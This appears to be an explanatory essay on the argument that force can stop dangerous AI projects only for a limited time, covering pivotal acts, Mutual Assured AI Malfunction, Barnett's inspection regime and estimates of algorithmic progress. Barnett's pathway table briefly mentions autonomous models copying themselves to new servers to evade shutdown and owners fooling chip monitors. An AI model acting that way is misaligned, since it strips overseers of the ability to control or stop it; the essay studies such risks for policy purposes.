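# The Closing Window for Preemptive Action Against Dangerous AI Projects

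## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers on AI safety argue that force can stop a dangerous AI project only for a limited time. While few actors can build the most capable systems, a government or another powerful actor can find them and make them stop, whether by legal order, by cutting off their chips, by sabotage or with weapons. Over time, better methods and cheaper computing let more actors build such systems, and copying lets more actors run them. Past some point, there are too many actors for force to work. Some people who accept this closing-window argument conclude that whoever would use force should use it early, while others conclude that nobody should count on force.

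Suppose three companies are each training a very capable model in a data centre whose address is public. A government that fears the result can order the companies to stop, block their next delivery of chips or, at the extreme, destroy the buildings. If one company finishes its model and posts it on the internet, and a thousand people in dozens of countries download it, the government can still close the three data centres. But it has no list of the thousand copies, and each copy can be used to make more.

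### Building a model and running one

Developers train a model by passing a very large amount of data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or carry out a task. Training takes far more computing power than inference. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes a few.

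Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. Training on that scale takes large buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.

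Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Whoever has them can run the model, copy it, or change its behaviour with further training. Barnett says the largest models that anyone can download are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The developer then cannot cut off a user or switch the model off, as developers can when they keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

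Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains on them, which does not require a copy of the stronger model's weights.

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) calculate that inspectors would have to monitor clusters of chips three times smaller each year to keep the same assurance. After five years, the clusters would be about 240 times smaller. They write that ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if the trend continues.

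Capable actors can be builders or holders. A builder can train a model of a given capability, so cheaper training adds builders. A holder has a copy of a trained model and can run it, whoever trained it. A theft or an open-weight release therefore adds holders immediately, perhaps thousands in a day.

### Who would use force, and how soon

Coercion here means making a developer stop against its will. A government is the obvious candidate to do this. It can use the law against companies on its own territory but needs other means abroad. One plan for coercion abroad appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under this plan, great powers would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The paper calls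 this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

A coalition of states could also do it. Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement for that purpose, and Barnett builds on it with compute limits and mutual inspection. Choosing between a coalition and a single state partly means choosing how much rivalry to accept. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares several such plans, from a worldwide pause in AI chip production to states deterring each other with threats of sabotage.

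A leading AI developer might itself use an AI system it trusts to stop anyone else from completing a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Writers on AI risk call this a pivotal act, meaning one decisive act by a leading project that stops others from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, gave a much-discussed account of the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

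Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run models. He does not propose this as a plan, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an act would have to be to keep somebody else from destroying the world within months or a few years. He also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning ones that an AI too weak to be dangerous could make possible. People cannot stop all their competitors today because the competitors resist and are about as strong as they are. In his view, stopping them would therefore take an AI that can do things its owners could not work out for themselves, and such an AI is dangerous unless its makers have already learned how to make it safe. A court order or an air strike does not require solving that problem first, but a pivotal act does, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to solve it.

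Other writers object to the intention itself. The forum post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* predicts that a team planning to shut down every rival by force will get along badly and be hard to manage. It also predicts that a team that acquired the technology would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves or shut it down, and so might act rashly. A follow-up post, *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, accepts that no weak pivotal act exists but treats this as a reason why no single actor should try to bring about the outcome alone. These objections are aimed at a lone developer acting on its own, and have less force against a public authority or a treaty body.

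The term "pivotal act" also has a strict sense. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes people who stretch it to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A raid on one data centre would be coercion and might cause a useful delay, but it would not be a pivotal act unless it also kept everyone else from trying again.

Strategists distinguish preemption, which responds to an imminent attack, from prevention, which responds to a danger that may come later, often because a rival is growing stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might reassure its rivals, follows this distinction and classes an attack launched for fear of another state's future lead in AI as preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues use the terms more loosely. They define MAIM by "preventive sabotage", then describe a government superintelligence project as "vulnerable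 to preemptive attack". Their historical parallels are preventive in the strict sense: Bertrand Russell's proposal of nuclear strikes to thwart the rise of the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

With AI, it is hard to avoid blurring imminent and distant dangers, because nobody can say what imminence would look like. Barnett points out that no one knows what capabilities a system will have before its developers train it, so an observer of a training run cannot tell whether a catastrophe is weeks away or not coming at all. If the danger becomes clear only after the capability has spread, a government that waits for that clarity will act too late. This argument is the same for near and distant dangers, so one word can cover both. The usual word is preemption, meaning coercive action that stops an AI project before it does the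 feared harm.

### The argument step by step

With those terms in place the argument is short.

1. Some AI projects could produce systems dangerous enough to warrant coercion.
2. Coercion works only if the coercer can find the project, reach it and keep it stopped.
3. That is practical while builders are few and need large, visible resources.
4. The number of capable actors grows.
5. So coercion stops being practical.

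Two conclusions compete for the last place:

- 6a. Therefore, act sooner.
- 6b. Therefore, do not rely on coercion.

The window opens when coercion could be justified and targeted, and closes when too many actors are capable for it to work. Until there is some evidence about which projects are dangerous, a coercer has no target and little justification. If capability spreads faster than that evidence accumulates, the window may never open.

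Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to develop a harmful system, or could be modified to do either. A model whose only dangerous ability was excellent AI research would qualify. This broad definition opens the window for preemptive action earlier, since a government need not wait for a weapon. It also weakens the case for force, because the owners of a research tool can truthfully reply that their system has hurt nobody and could not do so in its current form.

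The premise that capable actors multiply covers both builders and holders of models, whose numbers grow for different reasons. When training gets cheaper, new builders appear over years, and a government might see the window narrowing. When a model is published or stolen, its new holders need no large building or unusual supply of power, so the visibility of training sites no longer helps a government find them. The window for that model can close overnight, even if the number of builders has not changed.

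The argument that preemption will become impractical holds only if capable actors multiply faster than the coercer's means of finding and stopping them. Those means may also improve, through better intelligence, chips that report their own location, or AI systems that carry out inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help in a far future when AI development needs less centralisation or less compute. The two sides can disagree about which will grow faster even when they accept the same figures about costs.

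How many actors are too many depends on how much harm one of them can do. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a small number of states that refuse to cooperate. But if a single project anywhere could cause a catastrophe, stopping nine in ten could still leave much of the risk in place. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable actor independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 97 percent with three actors, 37 percent with a hundred, and about 0.004 percent with a thousand. Where one actor can do only limited damage, partial enforcement is still useful and the window closes much more gradually.

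The advice to act sooner is also ambiguous. It can mean striking earlier at a project that looks threatening, or putting controls in place earlier so that capability spreads more slowly and nobody has to strike. Barnett means controls, and the paper's proposals stop short of halting AI development. A reader can accept this advice and still decline to rely on force. The two conclusions conflict only if acting sooner means attacking sooner.

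### How the idea developed

An early version of the argument appears in Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some fail if even one person defects, some need a majority, and some need only one concentrated, well-funded effort. He thought that halting a technology usually takes unanimity, which he considered impossible. A single effort could succeed if the first AI to cross some key threshold could hold back the rest. One of his scenarios requires AI projects to be "sufficiently sparse", so that no rival crosses the threshold before the leader is strong enough to overcome all opposition.

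The chapter also contains the most often quoted remark on this subject, Yudkowsky's Moore's Law of Mad Science, which says that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" falls by one point every 18 months. The name plays on Moore's Law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The remark is a joke and its rate isn't based on any measurement, but its premise is serious. More computing power lets less able people build AI without helping them make it safe. Yudkowsky also described a grimmer case, in which one AI can destroy humanity whatever protective systems exist and no AI can prevent researchers from building one AI after another. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

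By 2022 hardware had replaced cleverness as the scarce ingredient in building AGI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that humanity cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it, followed by weaker and weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power. The two years are an estimate of follower lag, the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader has already shown. Yudkowsky offers no data for this estimate. He also argued that if powerful actors all hold back together, they only delay this outcome, unless hardware and software progress both nearly stop worldwide.

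In the comments under the original post, a reader called evhub dismissed this as "just answering a particular bad plan", while another thought the dismissal too quick. Evhub has a point about scope, because Yudkowsky rebuts the plan of collective refusal there and does not show that coercion fails. Yudkowsky goes on to infer that the leader must perform a pivotal act while only one or a few actors have AGI. This is the closing-window argument with "act sooner" as its conclusion and a private developer as the one who acts.

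States took over that role in later versions. Wikipedia's biography of Yudkowsky describes a 2023 opinion piece in *Time* magazine that called for an international halt to AI development, with participating countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Two years later Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the pursuit of an AI superweapon could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". The phrase is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's, but their window closes because a single rival grows too strong to attack, whereas his closes because too many actors have become capable. The remedies therefore differ. Hendrycks and colleagues would use threats of sabotage to restrain great powers, whose intentions a threat can change, and would keep chips and weights out of the hands of terrorists and small hostile states. Sabotage in their scheme thus works only among a few large opponents,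 and the scheme depends on nonproliferation to keep the number small.

In the same year, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis hoped that surveillance of computing could leave out consumer computers, except where capable models had already spread or where dangerous work had come to need very little compute. The window for preemptive action closes in these two ways, as more people hold capable models and as more people become able to build dangerous ones.

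*The Closing Window* is the fullest statement of the idea so far. Barnett asks whether governments could still restrict further frontier development if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk, and lists fifteen developments that could take that ability away. They fall into four groups: loss of control over hardware, erosion of limits on training compute, the creation or release of dangerous models, and politics. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. The political developments, which include public dependence on AI and lobbying by AI companies, extend the older argument because they could leave a government unable to act against a project even if it knew where every project was.

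Barnett is also the most explicit about timing. A point of no return is the moment after which nobody can impose restraint without unacceptable consequences, and Barnett warns that no one can locate it in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off catastrophic development without human help. Governments may learn only afterwards that they have crossed the line. Barnett therefore advises them to start tracking chips and developing monitoring tools now, at what the paper describes as relatively small cost, whether or not they ever decide to halt anything.

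## What has to hold for coercion to work

Barnett advises tracking chips, but this is useful only if governments can act on what they learn. The closing-window argument assumes they can while builders are few and need large, visible resources. Five conditions make that assumption precise enough to test.

1. The coercer can count the projects, and so can tell whether it has stopped them all.
2. It can find each project in time, before the project produces what the coercer fears.
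3. It can reach each project, by law, by cutting off supplies, by sabotage or by force.
4. The stop lasts longer than the owner needs to rebuild.
5. The coercer can bear the cost, including retaliation, harm to bystanders and the loss of whatever good the project was doing.

Destroying a building stops the work only until the owner rebuilds. A coercer who wants more than a delay has to keep the owner from getting new chips, be ready to strike again, or use the delay to reach an agreement. The replacement may also be easier to build than the original. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an owner who rebuilds after two years needs a ninth as much.

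### A very large cluster and a small hidden one

Suppose a well-known company trains its models on a cluster of 100,000 chips linked to work on one job. Clusters of this size are fairly easy to count because, Barnett writes, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Finding them should also be easy, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite images to reveal undeclared sites. But a satellite cannot show what the model inside can do, so it is less certain that they will be found in time.

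The coercer can also reach the cluster. A government can order a domestic company to stop. For clusters abroad, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying the site would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get into a buried site. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that data centres of this size are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

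Keeping the cluster stopped is harder. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from Barnett's institute, points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If sabotage spoils a run, they can restart from the last good copy. Sabotaging the hardware may also damage only part of it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit.

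The 2026 war in Iran showed what physical damage does to a large computing service. A few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the sites went offline and that banking and payments suffered outages. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, describes the disruption as localized and limited compared with earlier software failures at Amazon, which had spread worldwide. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions and warned, in a statement carried by Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), that recovery would take a long time. Six months later it gave up on several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates,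 according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). By then most customers of the Emirates sites were running again elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still copy, but Amazon could not recover what customers in Bahrain had not moved in time.

The Amazon sites ran general cloud services. An AI developer with a copy of a partly trained model in another region could likewise resume training there, but only if it had tens of thousands of spare chips. An attack is therefore most effective when the coercer can also cut off replacement chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

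How much a government loses by using coercion depends mostly on who owns the cluster. With a court order against a domestic company, it loses money and political support. It could lose far more by attacking another nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The victim would also have to guess the attacker's motive. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival. A government that attacks for safety may look exactly like one that wants the lead, which makes retaliation more likely.

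Counting chips would not work if somebody put 500 of them in a rented warehouse in a country that does not cooperate with inspectors. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that they may refuse to open military sites. Even a state with nothing to hide has to convince its rivals of that. Satellites are little help either, because 500 chips use less than a megawatt, which is ordinary for a factory. The best clue may be the staff, because Barnett observes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might have trouble recruiting them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

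If the coercer finds the warehouse, police or a small raiding party could shut it down in an hour. But the owner may keep copies of the model elsewhere, and 500 chips are much easier to replace than 100,000. Searching for every such warehouse is much harder than raiding one, because it means inspecting private buildings in every country, indefinitely.

The need for large, visible resources is a good reason to think that states can count, find and reach dangerous AI projects. It is a weaker reason to think that they can keep a project stopped, and it does not make the consequences of attacking a great power any more acceptable. A warehouse of 500 chips could not train a frontier model today, but by Barnett's figures it could run one, so hidden sites already matter to anyone worried about who has such models.

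### Stopping every project

The number of projects matters because the coercer may need to succeed against all of them. If it stops each of n projects independently with probability p, it stops all of them with probability pⁿ. The table uses p = 0.9, which would be a very good record for an intelligence service.

| Projects | Chance of stopping all | Projects expected to escape | Success rate per project needed for a 90% chance of stopping all |
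|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.3 | 96.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 2 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10 | 99.9% |

This severe test is the right one only if a single escaped project is very likely to cause a catastrophe. If each active project instead carries the 1 percent yearly risk assumed earlier, a coercer with a 90 percent chance of stopping each of a hundred projects would let about ten escape, but would still cut the chance of a catastrophe that year from 63 percent to just under 10 percent.

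The formula also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is often wrong. Suppose 20 projects buy their chips from the same manufacturer, and a cut-off at the factory stops either all of them or none. If the cut-off works with probability 0.9, the chance of stopping all 20 is 90 percent instead of 12 percent. But there is also a 10 percent chance that all 20 carry on, which would almost never happen if the attempts were independent.

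Governments can create such shared dependence deliberately. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering those buyers towards renting computing power from large cloud companies. Many small projects would then run in a few large data centres, and one order to a cloud company could stop dozens of them. But cutting off supply at the factory does not affect chips that owners already have. Dependence between projects can also work against the coercer. After the first raid, other projects know to move or hide, and any project that learns a method for fooling monitors can use it.

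### When the window opens

The five conditions describe when coercion would work. To justify using it, a government also needs enough evidence against a specific project to persuade a court, its allies or at least its own cabinet.

The window therefore opens when that evidence appears, and it closes when so many projects fail at least one of the five conditions that the remaining risk is unacceptable. If the closing date comes before the evidence, there is no window.

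Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model in January, and by the following January too many others have one for coercion to work. If tests demonstrate the danger in June, a government has seven months to act. If the proof is an accident eighteen months after the model was finished, it comes six months too late, because the government could not have justified acting before the accident.

Evidence tends to come late. MIRI notes that developers have not been able to predict even how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Models also keep improving after their main training as developers train them further and connect them to tools, so a reassuring test result can go out of date. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

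Barnett proposes opening the window for preemptive action earlier by requiring reports on capabilities and incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and possibly placing permanent inspectors inside AI companies. A government could also act earlier by accepting weaker evidence, but it would then stop more harmless projects.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM, the regime of mutual threats of sabotage, avoids the problem of proof because a state only has to be frightened enough of a rival's project to sabotage it, without having to convince anyone else that the project is dangerous.

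Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state whose rival is approaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may develop weapons that cancel out other states' nuclear deterrents. The state's survival is at risk either way, so it has reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and it can do so because large clusters are exposed. Knowing this, the rival expects to lose the project, sees less to gain by racing, and holds back. The same reasoning applies to the first state, so both sides hold back.

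*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI superpowers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each can deter the others' bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. In its view, this requires a shared understanding but no treaty. The clearest trigger for sabotage is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

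The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

For the standoff to stay stable, each side has to know that the other is ready to act, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. The two sides would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable. They would also build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that states could leave ordinary AI services alone. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

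Comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence can mislead, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, a state disables the project before the harm occurs. MAIM is therefore a form of preemption. It does not require a force that can survive a first strike, and it may deter a developer even if the developer could never prove who sabotaged its project.

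### Objections and replies

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether states could see enough of AI progress to act sensibly. He argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms and better use of data can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model developed for much less than comparable American ones. Progress could come too quickly to detect, and it takes place in many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying on those laboratories also creates tension, because the same spies could steal the research.

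A state that misreads the signs might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Arnold thinks fear of missing a breakthrough could set off a spiral, since each side knows the other might strike first and so has a reason to strike sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that it would do so in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not help a state find a project in time. Arnold's example of DeepSeek's R1 is less worrying than it first appears, because DeepSeek released the model openly and nobody had reason to sabotage it. The example shows that officials can badly misjudge a competitor's costs, but not how often they would overlook a bid for military dominance.

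A deterrent needs a line that the other side must cross to get what it wants, and the deterring state must be able to see it happen. MIRI's main objection is that automated AI research comes far too late to be that line, since a state that has reached it may be only a short step from decisive power. Progress towards it is also gradual, so a developer can advance in increments that are each too small to justify an attack.

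MIRI also finds a circularity here. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of computing power into data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interrupt it. They also argue that the line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

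A vague line deters a rival that fears it may be close to crossing it, but it is less help to the state making the threat, which still has to judge how far the rival has gone. MIRI's early line would make that judgement much easier, because factories and large data centres are visible. But the state would be threatening a country over buildings that have harmed nobody and may never do so, and the line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

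Another dispute is about how much sabotage can achieve. MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects but doubts that delay would deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The sample is small, as MIRI admits, and players in a game risk nothing by carrying on.

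Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to give in, because it loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that keeps racing has to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones. If the state fortifies its sites and refuses inspections, others learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. This claim is much weaker and easier to defend than the one in the original paper, which is that states must assume rivals will disable any bid for an AI monopoly before it nears completion.

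Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would behave as MAIM expects. Most people see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM would need both attitudes to change. Leaders would also have to be very confident that superintelligence leads to domination before they risked a war over it. Superintelligence may not lead to domination, since China was only about six months behind the United States when Wildeford and Delaney wrote, and a country that falls behind might steal the leader's model.

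Hendrycks and Khoja also describe an alternative for the United States, which could hide and fortify its projects and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. A commenter on their article argues that a lead of a few months could become a large gap in ability once AI systems speed up research, and that stealing a model is itself a way to cancel a rival's advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to follow strategic facts, as they did with nuclear weapons.

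MAIM's defenders and critics agree that it depends on AI development staying concentrated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects this deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving, but grants that it could buy time to solve technical problems. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article urges states to preserve their mutual vulnerability as AI needs less centralised computing, perhaps by agreeing to centralise computing anyway. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

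### Barnett's restraint regime

Barnett draws the early line that MIRI asks for and adds a system of inspection, following the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. States would ban any training run above a set amount of compute. They would move every group of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where devices would check that the chips aren't used for banned training. They would also track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites, and restrict research that would make the compute limit useless. Each state would apply these rules at home and let others verify that it does.

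People could keep using existing AI systems under this regime, because Barnett does not regard them as catastrophically dangerous. If states stopped trusting the monitors, they could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, though they would lose the economic value of running AI.

The regime changes which of the five conditions are hard to meet. Registers and monitors make it easier to count projects and find them, and control of chip production slows rebuilding. Force remains a last resort. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably also be worried enough to punish violations elsewhere. The harder part is political, because rival powers have to let each other's inspectors in. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear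 sites under them despite deep distrust.

Each of Barnett's fifteen pathways could leave governments unable to set up or maintain such a regime, but some would be much harder to reverse than others.

| Pathway | What happens | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Developers can train dangerous models below the compute limit | Almost impossible |
| New paradigms and inference scaling | A far more efficient method, or running a model for longer, produces dangerous abilities without a huge training run | Almost impossible |
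| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Somebody trains one, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Release of such a model | Publication or theft puts the weights beyond recall | Almost impossible |
| Release of autonomous models | A model copies itself to new servers and evades shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Existing chips become untrackable | Smuggling, stockpiling and wide sales put too many chips outside official records | Difficult |
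| New chip production becomes untrackable | Manufacturing spreads beyond a few factories | Difficult |
| Distributed training | Developers train one model across many small sites that each obey the rules | Difficult |
| Research restrictions fail | Researchers move abroad, states run secret programmes, or AI does the research | Difficult |
| Dependence and public support | Economies rely on AI and voters oppose restraint | Difficult |
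| Geopolitical changes | More countries matter in AI, fewer follow Washington or Beijing, or the two go to war | Difficult |
| Subversion of chip monitoring | Owners fool the monitors, or rivals stop trusting them | Reversible |
| AI company influence | Companies lobby successfully against restraint | Reversible |
| Refusal of verification | Major powers will not admit inspectors | Reversible |
| Weak deterrence and enforcement | Leaders will not punish violations | Reversible |

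The grades are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. The five pathways graded almost impossible to reverse all involve something people can copy, either knowledge of a method or model weights. Several of the difficult ones involve physical things, such as chips and factories, which governments could in principle collect or control again at great expense. All four reversible ones depend on decisions that governments and companies could change, or on monitoring devices that engineers could improve.

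A reversible failure can still have irreversible results. In Barnett's map of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the other fourteen, including the refusal of verification, could directly cause somebody to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. A government that turns inspectors away can change its mind a year later, but by then a developer on its territory may have trained a dangerous model, and the inspectors would have no way to confirm that all the copies were gone.

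## Falling training costs and the spread of computing power

Most of Barnett's fifteen pathways require something to go wrong, such as a theft, a war or a bad decision, but continued algorithmic progress only requires researchers to keep working. The speed of that progress largely determines how long the number of builders stays small.

### Why the same model gets cheaper to train

Training a capable AI model is getting cheaper because a dollar buys more computing power and better training methods need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that AI chips have doubled their calculations per dollar about every two years. Training methods have improved faster still. The cost of training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to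 $5 in 2021.

Some of the improvement comes from better designs. The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, makes better use of large amounts of compute than the LSTM, which it replaced. Developers also used to make their models too big for the amount of text they trained on, and correcting the balance saved compute.

Better training data may matter even more than better algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not very different algorithmically, though they were released almost six years apart. Yet if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model would be a million times more efficient. Part of the explanation is that developers now filter their training text heavily, aim it at the tasks they care about, and often have a stronger model write it, a form of distillation.

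### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Barnett quotes estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, the amount of text it trained on, and how well it predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. It fits a formula that predicts this score from size and data, with the same size and data giving a better score each year. The compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, which is a little under a threefold fall each year.

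This covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2023, developers have improved models a great deal through later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and to reason through problems before answering.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also led the drafting of the international agreement that Barnett builds on. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The average fall, with more weight on the levels that had better data, is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold.

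The individual slopes vary widely, from a 30,000-fold fall per year at one score level to a twofold fall at the next level up. In the comments, a critic suggested that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result, since almost any later model would look efficient beside them. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model and found an average fall of 44-fold per year and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic's other objections stand. Newer models may have trained for the benchmarks themselves, and reasoning models use more compute each time they run, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, and the critic's forecast works out to about 13-fold.

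Epoch AI surveyed the published estimates and arrived at a best guess between the extremes, of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with a likely range of twofold to 50-fold. The survey's author, who co-wrote the threefold study, acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no long, consistent record exists. The threefold study also assumed that every developer had equally good methods in any given year. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

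The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Some measure how much further a leader could get with the same compute. Others measure what Scher calls catch-up, which is how much less compute a follower needs to match an existing result. Catch-up is probably faster, because the follower knows the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's model. It is also the relevant rate for estimating how many developers could build such systems in the future, which is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously despite their noise.

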